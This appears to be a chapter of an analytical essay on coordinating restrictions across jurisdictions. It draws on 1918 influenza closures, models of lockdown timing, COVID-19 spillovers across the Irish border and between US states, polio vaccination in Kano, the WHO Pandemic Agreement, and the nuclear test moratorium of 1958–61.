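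The historical record is also disputed. *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (2007), by the historian John Barry, challenged accounts of what the two cities had done. In CIDRAP's *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007), the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm objected more broadly that historians know what officials ordered but not how people behaved. Richard Hatchett replied that it matters less whether the orders or private caution reduced transmission, as long as the policies led to better outcomes. That reply works only if the policies caused the caution. If people stayed at home because their neighbours were dying, an order issued before anyone had died might have achieved less.

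The three studies agree, but they cover the same epidemic and rely on similar death records, so they are not three independent confirmations. There is fairly good evidence that early action lowered the peak, but much weaker evidence that it greatly reduced total deaths.

### Towns that kept influenza out

These cities were trying to limit an epidemic that had already arrived, but some places in Alaska tried to keep it out. Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund (2025), in *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA*, studied 14 communities using newspapers, official records and death certificates. Eight restricted travel or quarantined arrivals, with armed guards at stations on the trails, and reported no deaths from influenza or pneumonia during the first wave. Fairbanks, a town of about 3,500, kept its restrictions for 80 days. Health officers periodically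 examined residents and gave those without influenza a band to wear.

Cape Nome reopened too soon. It imposed a quarantine when the last steamship of the season arrived on 20 October, but lifted it after three days because the passengers had no symptoms, although people can pass on influenza a day or two before they feel ill. Deaths began in early November, and 334 people died, about 8.5% of the population, compared with an average of 3.7% in the parts of Alaska that reported deaths. Douglas closed itself to outsiders for 41 days and had its first deaths when it reopened in December. It soon restored the restrictions and made masks compulsory. Six people died there.

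Timing worked differently in these towns than in St. Louis. A town with no infections must stay closed until its neighbours are no longer a threat, but it does not need to wait for immunity to build up. Alaskan health officers therefore lifted restrictions only when they saw no new cases in their own community or in neighbouring ones.

Rough terrain and a lack of snow had already reduced travel that autumn, and Khakurel and colleagues could include only places with surviving records. But Markel, Stern and colleagues (2006), in *Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic*, also identified several small American communities that may have kept influenza out. They included a naval station and a school for the blind, which could control entry far more easily than a city could.

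### A restriction that can be used only once

Marc Lipsitch, who worked with Hatchett on the 1918 study, told CIDRAP that the major benefit of slowing transmission is time to develop a vaccine, and that "anything else is just delay". Whether that is true depends on when the restriction begins. In *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021) modelled a short restriction that a government can impose only once. In their main example, each infected person would initially infect 2.5 others, and the restriction prevents four in five transmissions and lasts twice as long as a person typically stays infectious. The figure of 2.5 is in the middle of the range that Mills and colleagues estimated for the 1918 virus, according to *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics*.

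Suppose the government acts at the first cases and the reproduction number falls from 2.5 to 0.5. By the end of the restriction, infections have fallen to about 37% of their starting level. They return to their starting level in two thirds of an infectious period, so the restriction delays the same epidemic by about 2.7 infectious periods. If people are infectious for six days, a 12-day closure delays it by 16 days.

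A later start gives the restriction more infections to prevent. Solving the standard epidemic equations with the same numbers gives these results:

| Start of the restriction | Largest share infected at one time | Share infected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 23% | 89% |
| At the first cases | 23%, but later | 89%, but later |
| When 22% have caught the disease | 12% | 84% |
| When 55% have caught the disease | 23% | 77% |

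With a reproduction number of 2.5, infections start to decline once 60% of people have caught the disease, but an unrestricted epidemic goes on to reach 89%. A restriction close to the peak prevents many of the infections beyond 60% by stopping many infectious people from infecting anyone else. To keep the peak as low as possible, the government has to act sooner, at the point where the wave before the restriction and the rebound after it will be equally high. No single starting date achieves the longest delay, the lowest peak and the fewest infections together.

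Di Lauro and colleagues describe two examples from the 2009 influenza pandemic. Many schools closed after their first case and reopened with nearly as many susceptible pupils as before, so they gained time but could still expect an outbreak of about the same size. In Britain, the summer holidays came when the epidemic was well under way, and they seem to have split it into two smaller waves and significantly reduced the total number of infections.

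Waiting for the peak of a dangerous epidemic means accepting many deaths. Di Lauro and colleagues cite estimates that COVID-19 killed between 0.5% and 1% of the people it infected. If a country of 10 million let 55% of its people catch it before acting, roughly 27,500 to 55,000 of those already infected would die, even if hospitals could cope. The government would also have to recognise the right moment while cases were growing fast. When the aim is a low peak, starting slightly too late does more harm than starting slightly too early.

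The argument for waiting also holds only if no better response is coming. Di Lauro and colleagues recommend acting early if a treatment or vaccine is on its way, or if the government can use the time to expand testing and contact tracing. Advocates of pausing a technology make the same case when they expect safety research to advance during the pause. In 1918 no effective vaccine arrived in time, so merely delaying infections achieved less than it did in 2020, when the first COVID-19 vaccines became available within a year.

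Governments may not know in advance whether they can repeat or extend a restriction. Di Lauro and colleagues suggest asking whether policymakers would keep it in place if infections stayed high and lifting it would make them rise. If so, they do not need to save it for the peak. St. Louis, for example, was willing to close twice.

### A common date or a common trigger

If the best moment to act depends on the stage of an outbreak, regions at different stages should not all act on the same date. Di Lauro and colleagues tested this by simulating nine communities arranged in a line, each weakly connected to its neighbours. They compared three rules for when a community would impose its one restriction: when its own infections passed a threshold, when the average across all nine did, or when the first community's did. Under the last two rules, all nine acted together. They repeated the simulations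 for 100 sets of randomly chosen connections.

Local timing reduced both total infections and the peak the most. In one population, it lowered the share of people who caught the disease from 75% to 63%, with a restriction as strong and as long as before. Restricting all communities on the same dates achieved much less, because the epidemic was nearly over in some and had hardly begun in others.

Delaying the epidemic, by contrast, depended mostly on a fast response in the community where the disease first appeared. Whether the other communities closed at the same time made little difference. Di Lauro and colleagues therefore suggest a mixed approach, in which the first community acts immediately and the others time their restrictions to their own outbreaks.

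Pennsylvania's order of 3 October 1918 set one date for the whole state. Two days earlier, Philadelphia had reported 635 new civilian cases in 24 hours, while a Pittsburgh newspaper was reporting that city's first, according to the Influenza Encyclopedia. Pittsburgh's deaths peaked almost three weeks after Philadelphia's and about half as high, but its total death rate was the highest of the 43 cities. The shared date explains only part of this, because Pittsburgh did not close its schools until 24 October and the state lifted the ban on gatherings on 2 November, just before the city's deaths peaked. Deaths had also begun to accelerate in Pittsburgh only two days later than in Philadelphia, so its outbreak was probably more advanced than the newspaper report suggested.

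Karatayev, Anand and Bauch (2020), in *Local lockdowns outperform global lockdown*, compared province-wide with county-by-county closures in a model of Ontario's 49 counties during COVID-19. After an initial province-wide closure of 75 days, schools and workplaces closed again whenever confirmed cases passed a threshold, counted either across the province or within each county. With the best threshold for each approach, closing by county required 22% fewer person-days of closure (one person living under closure for one day) and led to a similar number of infections. Outbreaks persisted in large cities, but the virus often died out by chance in small counties, so a province-wide closure shut many places that had almost no cases.

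Local closure worked best when every county used the same threshold. When thresholds varied, both infections and days of closure rose. Counties that were slow to close spread infections to their neighbours, which then had to close more often. Differences in how much counties tested caused similar problems.

In the European simulations, synchronised lockdowns did far better than lockdowns staggered at random, which could leave a country open while its cases soared. A local trigger keeps a place open only while it has few confirmed cases and closes it if an imported outbreak grows, so the poor results of random staggering are not evidence against local triggers.

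The two studies also had different aims. The European team wanted to end transmission across the continent, and a single region with an active outbreak can prevent that. Di Lauro and colleagues assumed that the disease was already established and did not study elimination. When the aim is only to reduce the damage, infections within a community soon matter more than new arrivals, so the community can time its measures to its own epidemic.

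The amount of travel between regions also matters. If travel is very heavy, outbreaks rise and fall together, so a common trigger leads to action on nearly the same dates everywhere. If travel is moderate, infections cross borders but outbreaks don't rise and fall together, so a local trigger must either be low enough to catch imported cases early or include cases in neighbouring regions.

The main simulations in the Ontario study combined both approaches, starting with a common closure and then switching to local triggers. When Karatayev and colleagues removed the initial closure, county-by-county closures could do even better, but only if counties tested widely and closed after finding just a few cases. Ontario was probably not testing enough for that in spring 2020.

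## What one uncovered region exports: the Irish border, American states and polio

In the Ontario simulations, counties that closed late passed infections to their neighbours. This spread is harder to measure in real places because neighbouring regions share weather, holidays, news and new variants of a virus, so their cases often rise together even when few infections cross the border. Researchers therefore look for borders that people cross freely, with sharply different epidemics on either side.

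### The Irish border

Two governments are responsible for public health on the island of Ireland. The one in Dublin covers the Republic of Ireland, which has about 4.7 million people. Northern Ireland, with 1.9 million, is part of the United Kingdom, but its own executive in Belfast has powers over health. Many people live on one side of the border and work, shop or see friends on the other. In *Does high COVID-19 spread impact neighbouring countries?* (2021), Ahmed, May and colleagues estimated how many of the Republic's cases in the first pandemic year were due to higher infection rates in the North.

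The Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland both locked down in spring 2020 and relaxed restrictions over the summer, and their case rates were similar until the autumn. When cases rose in August and September, the Republic tightened its restrictions sooner and had a fairly small second wave. Northern Ireland's government put coordination with London ahead of coordination with Dublin, and the region's infection rate became one of the highest in the world. Both governments relaxed restrictions again at the end of November, and people travelling home for Christmas then brought in a new variant from England.

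The study compares counties inside the Republic with each other. All 26 counties used the same testing and reporting system and, apart from some local lockdowns, had the same rules. If the North was exporting infections, the five counties on the border should have had more cases per person than the other 21, and on average they did, with 60.4 confirmed cases per 1,000 people over the year, compared with 47.8 in the Republic as a whole. The border counties of Louth, Monaghan and Cavan were the only counties above 60. Donegal, also on the border, had more than 50, but so did Dublin and Limerick, which contain large cities. Leitrim, the fifth border county, did not have a high rate.

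The border counties averaged 15.7 more cases per 1,000 people than the other counties. They might have had more cases for some other reason, so Ahmed and colleagues adjusted for population density and rates of circulatory disease, which raised the estimate to 19.5.

Adjustment only accounts for measured differences between counties. To guard against unmeasured ones, the team used the latitude of each county's main town as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a county lies on the border but is not otherwise connected with its case numbers. The method predicts from latitude how likely a county is to be on the border, then tests whether cases rise with that prediction. Unmeasured differences should not distort the result unless they also run from south to north. The method gave an estimate of 21.0 extra cases per 1,000.

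The five counties have 457,682 residents, so 15.7 to 21.0 extra cases per 1,000 come to 7,186 to 9,611 cases. That is 26–35% of all cases in the border counties and 3–4% of cases in the Republic.

The range of 26–35% reflects only the choice between versions of the model. The statistical uncertainty is much wider, as expected with only 26 counties. For the estimate of 21.0, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.4 to 33.6, or about 14% to 56% of the border counties' cases.

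Latitude is also an imperfect safeguard, because anything else that changes from south to north within the Republic and affects infection would look like an effect of the border. Ahmed and colleagues consider this unlikely on a small island with a fairly uniform population, and their estimates hardly changed when they varied the other factors in the model. But they could not identify a particular decision at Stormont that caused the difference. Northern Ireland took similar measures to the Republic at slightly different times, and it is twice as densely populated. The estimate therefore covers everything that made infection more common in the North, probably including late restrictions.

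The national figure of 3–4% looks small mainly because only a tenth of the Republic's people live in the border counties. It is probably also too low, because the study compares the border counties with the rest of the country and so can only detect infections that stayed near where they arrived. If someone catches the virus in Northern Ireland and infects a colleague in Louth, that colleague may start an outbreak in Dublin. The Dublin cases also came from the North, but they raise the numbers away from the border and so narrow the gap between the two areas.

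Ahmed and colleagues conclude that controlling disease requires more coordination between neighbouring places than between places governed from the same capital. By their figures, the Republic's border counties could have avoided a substantial share of their cases, though less than half, if the North had had the same infection rate as the Republic.

### American states

In the United States, researchers have mostly measured people's movement, because lockdowns restrict it directly and infection counts were unreliable. States and counties issued shelter-in-place orders, which told residents to stay at home except for essential trips, on different dates in March and April 2020. In *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used location data from millions of phones in 2,502 counties to separate the effect of a place's own order from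 the effect of orders elsewhere.

They used difference-in-differences, which compares how movement changed in a county after its order with how it changed over the same days in counties that had no order yet. When they ignored orders elsewhere, a county's order seemed to reduce the number of places people visited by 6.0%. When they accounted for orders nearby, the county's own order reduced it by 4.0%, and orders in half of the surrounding area reduced it by another 2.3%. Some of the apparent effect of a county's own order therefore came from its neighbours' orders.

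People also respond to places that are far away. Holtz and colleagues used Facebook friendships to measure how closely counties were connected, and estimated that if every other state issued an order, people in the remaining state would visit 13% fewer places. By this estimate, orders in about 36% of the states connected to a given state reduced movement there as much as its own order did. People in Florida, for example, responded more to New York's order than to any other state's.

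To test whether people copied their friends or just heard about the orders, the team used the weather and shifts in which kinds of business people were visiting. Rain in one county keeps people there at home but has no direct effect on their friends in a dry county hundreds of miles away. If those friends also stay at home more, they are probably responding to what people in the rainy county are doing. A 3.0% fall in the number of places visited in connected counties led to a 5.6% fall in the county itself. The direction is plausible, but the size is hard to take literally, because if people everywhere reacted with almost twice the change they saw among their friends, a small change in one county would grow without limit as it passed back and forth.

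Three members of the team then studied what happened when states reopened. In *Interdependent program evaluation*, Zhao, Holtz and Aral (2021) divided each state's policies into early closures (such as bans on large gatherings), shelter-in-place orders and reopening. The ranges below cover four measures of movement, including the number of places people visited and the share who left home.

| Policy | Change in movement when a state adopts it | Change in that state when all other states adopt it |
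|---|---|---|
| Early closures | no clear effect | −6.1% to −8.2% |
| Shelter-in-place order | −2.8% to −3.5% | −8.3% to −11.7% |
| Reopening | +2.0% to +2.8% | +12.1% to +21.4% |

The last column sums the influence of all the other states, so on average a state still affected its own residents far more than any single other state did. But a governor who kept an order in force while the rest of the country reopened could still expect movement in the state to rise, by several times as much as the state's own reopening would have raised it.

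Zhao and colleagues are cautious about how much of this is cause and effect. Most states closed within a few weeks of each other, when everyone was hearing the same alarming news. If people stayed at home and governors acted because of that news, the analysis wrongly attributes an effect of the news to other states' orders. The team controlled for cases, deaths, unemployment and weather, but could not control for fear. The estimates for a state's own policy barely changed when the team added other states' policies to the model, which makes them more reliable than the larger estimates for other states' policies.

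#### Neighbours who stayed at home before they had to

*Staggered Health Policy Adoption* (Elenev, Quintero and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing counties in groups of three: one that issued an order, a neighbour that had not, and a county on the neighbour's far side. All three are in the same part of the country, and their residents probably heard much the same national news. If movement falls more in the middle county than in the far one, the likely reason is that the middle county borders the one with the order.

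Movement fell in the middle county too, by a third to a half of the drop in the county with the order. Most of this fall came from the middle county's residents staying at home, and it was concentrated in counties that shared local news media with the county with the order. An order therefore seems to work partly as a warning. People who hear that the next county has closed conclude that the danger is near and become more careful.

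From this, Elenev and colleagues estimate in the published paper that staggered orders could reduce movement by more than coordinated but delayed ones, which runs against the usual case for coordination. The average order in the United States began on 27 March. An earlier version of the paper, *Direct and Spillover Effects from Staggered Adoption of Health Policies* (2021), gives the examples of Alameda County, California, which acted on 16 March, and Lee County, South Carolina, which waited until 7 April. If all counties had agreed to act on the average date, Alameda would have waited another 11 days and its neighbours would have had no early warning.

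The argument depends on which date the counties would have agreed on. A common date of 16 March would presumably have done better than either alternative, and advocates of coordination usually mean something like that. Elenev and colleagues reply that such a comparison confuses the benefit of acting together with the benefit of acting early. That seems right, and the distinction matters because agreements take time to negotiate. If cases double every three days, as they did in Europe before governments intervened, they multiply nearly thirteenfold in 11 days. The result is a good reason for a county not to wait for others, but a much weaker reason for the others to delay.

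#### People who crossed the border

These spillovers were mostly helpful, since one county's closure made people elsewhere more careful. Residents of a closed county could also drive to an open one, a form of the leakage described earlier for carbon emissions. The evidence on how often they did so is mixed. Holtz and colleagues found that when only one of two paired counties had an order, travel from that county to the other rose by just 0.55%. Elenev and colleagues found that residents of counties with orders made fewer visits to neighbouring counties.

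Zhao and colleagues found much more leakage once states began to reopen. Travel from a county still under an order to a reopened one rose by 12–16% if the two were within 100 km of each other, and by 4–5% if they were farther apart. In Brown's *The cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, an article from MIT's business school, Sinan Aral gives the example of Georgia, which reopened in late April, before other states, and had 13% more visitors from outside.

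Timing may explain the difference. In March, people saw an order next door as a sign of danger, and shops across the county line did not attract them. By May they had spent weeks at home, and a neighbouring state that had reopened offered restaurants and haircuts. If timing is the explanation, leaving a restriction early undermines neighbours more than joining one late, though none of the three studies tests this directly.

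Unlike these studies, *Differential Impact of Social Distancing on COVID-19 Spread in the U.S.* measures infections. It reports that social distancing in one county significantly slowed the growth of infections in neighbouring counties. In some groups of counties, neighbours benefited even where distancing had no detectable effect in the county itself. This is odd if distancing protects neighbours by reducing infections at home, and shared regional trends might explain part of it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the spatial spillover effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on pandemic risk*, used phone data to estimate how policies changed movement across states, then put those changes into an epidemic model. By their estimate, spillovers explain 61% of the country's cumulative confirmed cases between January and early August 2020. The changes in movement are measured,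 but the model assumes a particular relationship between movement and infections, so the 61% depends partly on that assumption.

### How much coverage is enough

A gap in vaccination lasts longer than a gap in lockdowns. Once most children in a district have missed their doses, the district stays vulnerable until somebody vaccinates them, whatever its neighbours do. The damage depends on how far coverage falls below the threshold introduced earlier, the immune share of the population (1 − 1/R₀) at which an outbreak can no longer take off.

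Estimates of R₀ for polio vary with sanitation and crowding, but 5 to 7 is a common range. With R₀ at 6, the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/6, or about 83%. If the vaccine protects only nine children in ten, a health service has to vaccinate 83%/0.9, or about 93%, of children to reach that threshold. Oral polio vaccine protects fewer children per dose in many poor tropical areas, so campaigns there have to reach the same children several times.

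A country can vaccinate enough people on average and still have a region where outbreaks grow. Suppose, for simplicity, that a country has ten regions of equal population, R₀ is 5, the vaccine always works, and people mix mainly within their own region. The herd immunity threshold is then 80%. If nine regions have vaccinated 90% of their people and one has vaccinated 40%, the national average is 85%, which is above the threshold. In the nine regions, each infected person infects 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 others, so outbreaks die out. In the tenth, each infects 5 × 0.6 = 3 others, so the outbreak grows quickly.

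The effect of an infected traveller from the tenth region depends on coverage at the destination. In one of the nine covered regions, the traveller sets off a chain of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or about two infections in total, counting the traveller's own. A neighbouring country with 70% coverage is below the threshold, and each infected person there infects 1.5 others, so a single traveller may start an epidemic that continues without new cases from outside.

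*A health and economic evaluation of the spatial spillover effect* (Xie, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger for measles, which spreads more easily than polio and therefore has a higher threshold. Worldwide coverage with a first dose of measles vaccine fell from 86% in 2019 to 81% in 2021, and districts with low coverage can have outbreaks even in a country that has officially eliminated the disease. The United States officially eliminated measles in 2000 but had 58 cases in 2023 and 284 in 2024.

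### Kano, 2003–04

By 2003 an international campaign had eliminated polio from all but six countries: Nigeria, India, Pakistan, Afghanistan, Niger and Egypt. In the second half of that year, several states in northern Nigeria stopped giving children the vaccine. Most resumed within months, but Kano, the most populous, did so only at the end of July 2004.

Religious and political leaders in the north had claimed that Western governments had contaminated the vaccine with hormones to make Muslim girls infertile, or with HIV. The claims were false, but people in Kano had reasons to be suspicious. In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic, the drug company Pfizer had tested an experimental antibiotic on children in Kano, and families accused it of failing to get proper consent. Many parents rarely saw polio and wondered why strangers kept coming to the door with free drops for it when local clinics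 could not treat malaria or measles. Northern leaders also distrusted the federal government, which was promoting the campaign.

The dispute was about trust, and scientific reassurance from the federal government and WHO did not settle it. Kano's government agreed to resume vaccination after arranging for vaccine from a manufacturer in Indonesia, a Muslim-majority country, partly because Kano's leaders could trust that supplier.

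Reported polio cases in Nigeria rose from about 350 in 2003 to about 780 in 2004. The virus spread across West and Central Africa to Sudan, and from there to Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Indonesia. Yemen and Indonesia each had several hundred cases in 2005. Poliovirus descended from strains in northern Nigeria reached about 20 countries that had been free of the disease. Controlling these outbreaks cost more than $500 million, by the usual estimate.

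Kano's suspension does not explain all of that, although it made the source of infection larger. Vaccination in northern Nigeria had been patchy for years, and some neighbouring countries had imported the virus before the suspension began. The neighbours had also become more vulnerable, because the eradication programme tended to hold fewer mass campaigns in countries that were free of polio and to spend its money where the disease remained. Routine vaccination was weak too, so several of these countries had fallen below the threshold, and individual imported cases grew into epidemics.

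In response, 23 African countries held synchronised immunisation days in October 2004, aiming to vaccinate about 80 million children. They repeated them in November and in the following year. Vaccinators went from house to house on both sides of each border. If neighbouring countries had chosen different weeks, families moving between them could have missed both campaigns, and the virus could have survived in one country while the other was vaccinating.

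Most of the affected countries in West and Central Africa had stopped their outbreaks by the end of 2005. We cannot tell how much of this was due to vaccinating on the same dates and how much to the number of doses, because no comparable group of countries ran equally large campaigns on different dates. The campaign did not eliminate polio in northern Nigeria, where the outbreaks had started. The virus spread from there to neighbouring countries again a few years later, and Nigeria did not record its last case of wild polio until 2016.

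### Why governments did not align during COVID-19

Twenty-three countries could vaccinate children in the same week, but a few neighbouring governments could not agree on lockdowns, even though they all wanted fewer infections. Vaccination days were easier to coordinate because they cost each country little, foreign donors paid for much of the work, and a child who received the drops was better off whatever happened across the border. A lockdown is expensive for the place that imposes it, and part of the benefit goes to others.

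Outbreaks were at different stages, which made it hard to set a common date for restrictions. In March 2020, a single date would have been late for Alameda County and early for Lee County. Officials in a place with few cases had to explain to residents why they should lose their income over an epidemic somewhere else. The experience of 1918 suggests these officials may have been right to wait, provided they were watching for imported cases.

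Stages cannot be the whole explanation, because the two parts of Ireland had similar case rates until the autumn of 2020 and their governments still diverged. The Republic had even told its emergency health team to work with colleagues in Northern Ireland. Stormont coordinated with London instead, which was not unreasonable, since Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom and its workers relied on wage support from the British Treasury when businesses closed. A government with several neighbours may be unable to align with all of them.

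Ministers also answer only to their own voters. *Decentralized governance may lead to higher infection levels* points out that governors tend to choose the strategy that best serves their own citizens, although travellers then carry infections elsewhere. People in Donegal or Louth who caught the virus because of decisions at Stormont could not vote against the politicians responsible. The best argument for leaving such decisions to local governments, which the paper also gives, is that they know more about how their citizens live and what they need. A central authority could coordinate closures better but choose rules that suit nobody very well.

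The burden of restrictions also falls unevenly, which makes this worse. Holtz and colleagues built a simple model in which each state has a target for reducing movement and takes account of what its neighbours are doing. The following invented numbers illustrate the model but leave out the drawbacks of restrictions. State A wants to cut movement by 12% and state B by 8%. Each percentage point of restriction in one state also reduces movement in the other by half a point. If both adjust until they reach their targets, A imposes restrictions worth 10.7 points and B only 2.7. A's target is one and a half times B's, but A imposes four times the restrictions, and B gets two thirds of its reduction from A.

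In the full model, restrictions are costly, and states that act separately can be up to 69% worse off than states that coordinate. This figure measures welfare in the model, which depends only on missing the target and the cost of the policy. It does not estimate deaths or lost income. The more useful result is that states' policies differ more as spillovers grow, because cautious states have to make up for relaxed ones. The relaxed state has little reason to sign an agreement to end this arrangement unless the others offer it something in return.

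Legal powers were divided as well. American governors could issue and lift orders without asking their neighbours. On 23 April 2020 Illinois announced that it would extend its stay-at-home order, and the next day neighbouring Iowa announced plans to let many businesses reopen, according to Brown. The European Commission could recommend a common approach, but national governments made the decisions.

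European policies were most alike at the start of the pandemic, when nearly everyone was frightened and few governments knew what else to do. *European countries policy responses against SARS-Cov-2 in the context of vaccinations* (Agosto, Cerchiello and colleagues, 2025) compared ten countries from March to December 2021, after vaccines had arrived, and found that their strategies varied widely. In August, France, Italy, Portugal and Spain had much stricter policies than Britain, Czechia and Sweden. Agosto and colleagues think these differences probably contributed to differences in excess deaths, but they did not test this.

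### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The pandemic treaty that governments negotiated after COVID-19 leaves lockdowns to each country. WHO's member states adopted it, as the WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025), at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas, quotes a clause under which nothing in the agreement gives WHO's secretariat authority to change a country's laws or policies, or to require measures such as travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. A government that joins will therefore have no duty under the agreement to lock down when its neighbours do, or to stay locked down until they are ready to reopen.

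The agreement does create a regular conference where member countries review progress, and it expects each of them to prepare a national plan. This could still help governments time their lockdowns. In the simulations of governments that watched their neighbours' cases, much of the benefit came from sharing information and acting early, which governments can do without giving up control of lockdowns. But WHO stresses that sovereign states retain authority over carrying out the agreement.

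Countries cannot yet sign or ratify it because they must first finish an annex on sharing pathogens, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, which reproduces a WHO statement from May 2026. Under the annex, countries would quickly hand over samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria and receive a fair share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. Negotiators had hoped to present the annex to the Assembly that month but asked for up to another year.

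A round of talks in July also ended without agreement, Hindustan Times reported in *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Richer countries wanted users to have anonymous access to the genetic sequences. Poorer countries would then be unable to tell which companies had used their data, and would have no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. The dispute is again about who pays and who benefits, even though all sides want pathogens shared quickly. In November, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments recommitted to finishing the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2027, two years after they adopted the agreement.

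## Nuclear test moratoria, declared alone and together

Unlike an epidemic lockdown, which helps to protect neighbouring countries, a halt to nuclear testing may help a country's rivals. Designers need tests to find out whether a new weapon works, so a government that stops testing slows its own programme while others keep learning. Even so, nuclear powers have halted tests several times since 1958, sometimes alone and sometimes within months of each other.

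### The moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history with declassified documents. Fallout reached people far from the test sites, and public pressure to stop grew. On 31 March 1958, only days after finishing its largest series of tests so far, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop alone and called on the other two to follow.

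The United States and Britain kept testing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained about this in answers to *Pravda*, which Arkadev (1958) forwarded to the United Nations in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. The United States had set off more than 30 explosions between 28 April and 26 July, and Britain had begun a new series on the day it offered talks. Khrushchev declared the Soviet Union free to test again, and it was testing by late September.

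The Soviet halt had still put the American government under heavy political pressure, and a meeting of scientists from both sides in Geneva that summer gave President Dwight Eisenhower a technical reason to respond. The scientists studied whether anyone could test in secret and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations. The United States would then extend the halt one year at a time if inspections were working and wider arms control was making progress.

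Khrushchev objected that a one-year halt meant nothing, because preparing the next series of tests takes a year anyway. The same objection applied to his own halt, which had lasted about six months.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried through more tests before negotiations opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union continued for several days afterwards. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would keep to the suspension for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped. If Eisenhower had insisted on his own terms, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

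| Nuclear tests | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 47 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 | 0 |
| Britain | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Eisenhower gave up less by halting tests than the figures for 1958 suggest. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had advised him in March that the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year. A halt at that point would help preserve the American lead.

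French officials, whose country had not yet tested a weapon, said in August 1959 that the other countries' moratorium did not bind France, according to *French Bomb*, a newspaper report from Paris. France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Talks* reported that the following month the Soviet delegate at Geneva threatened that his country would resume testing if France tested again. He accused the United States and Britain of encouraging the French and benefiting from their results. Both countries denied this. Four explosions could hardly change the balance between countries that had each conducted far more, but because France belonged to NATO, the Soviet Union could argue that the other side had never really stopped testing.

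By the time the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the moratorium had no agreed terms left. The American commitment had expired at the end of 1959. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) promised only to announce any new tests in advance. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and, according to the White House (1961), gave the crisis over Berlin as its reason. It exploded the first weapon on 1 September.

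The Soviet Union had prepared to resume testing while it was still negotiating. At a later meeting recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Herbert Scoville of the CIA estimated that logistical work had probably begun in spring 1961 and that design work had continued vigorously since 1958. American laboratories had kept designing weapons too, but the government was not ready to test them on the same scale. President Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September (Kennedy 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*), but American atmospheric tests did not begin until the next April. By the end of 1961 the Soviet Union had held 59 tests and the United States 10. At the same meeting, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said that the Soviet series had clearly improved the Soviet stockpile.

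The 1958–61 moratorium is the best example of a test moratorium giving away an advantage, even though both sides had joined it. The Soviet Union gained by choosing when it ended. Testing also rebounded, much as infections do after a lockdown, because designers had accumulated almost three years of untested ideas. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France held 178 tests in 1962, compared with 116 in 1958.

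### Inspections and the treaty of 1963

The Soviet Union announced in 1961 that it was resuming tests, so better monitoring would not have exposed a secret one. Verification still mattered, because disagreement about it prevented the three governments from replacing their informal halt with a treaty.

Underground tests caused most of the difficulty in verifying a ban. Seismographs record both explosions and earthquakes, and in 1958 scientists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious events. According to Burr and Montford, its standard demand in the early 1960s was 20 inspections a year, enough to check 20% of the unidentified events in the Soviet Union. That implies about 100 such events a year. The Soviet Union usually offered three inspections, and at times none.

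Suppose inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test when they visit the site. If a country hides five tests among 100 events, 20 inspections have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one, and three have about a one-in-seven chance. American officials disagreed about how much inspection was enough. Some, including Secretary of State Christian Herter, accepted that an imperfect system could deter cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a foolproof one. Edward Teller, a leading weapons physicist, argued that a country could also muffle its underground explosions.

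The demand for inspections rested partly on a mistake by Air Force analysts, who had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that nobody found the error for years. If there had been 50 unidentified events instead of 100, ten inspections would have covered the same share as twenty of 100. By early 1963 Kennedy was prepared to consider six inspections or even five. Khrushchev would not go above three because, he later wrote, inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

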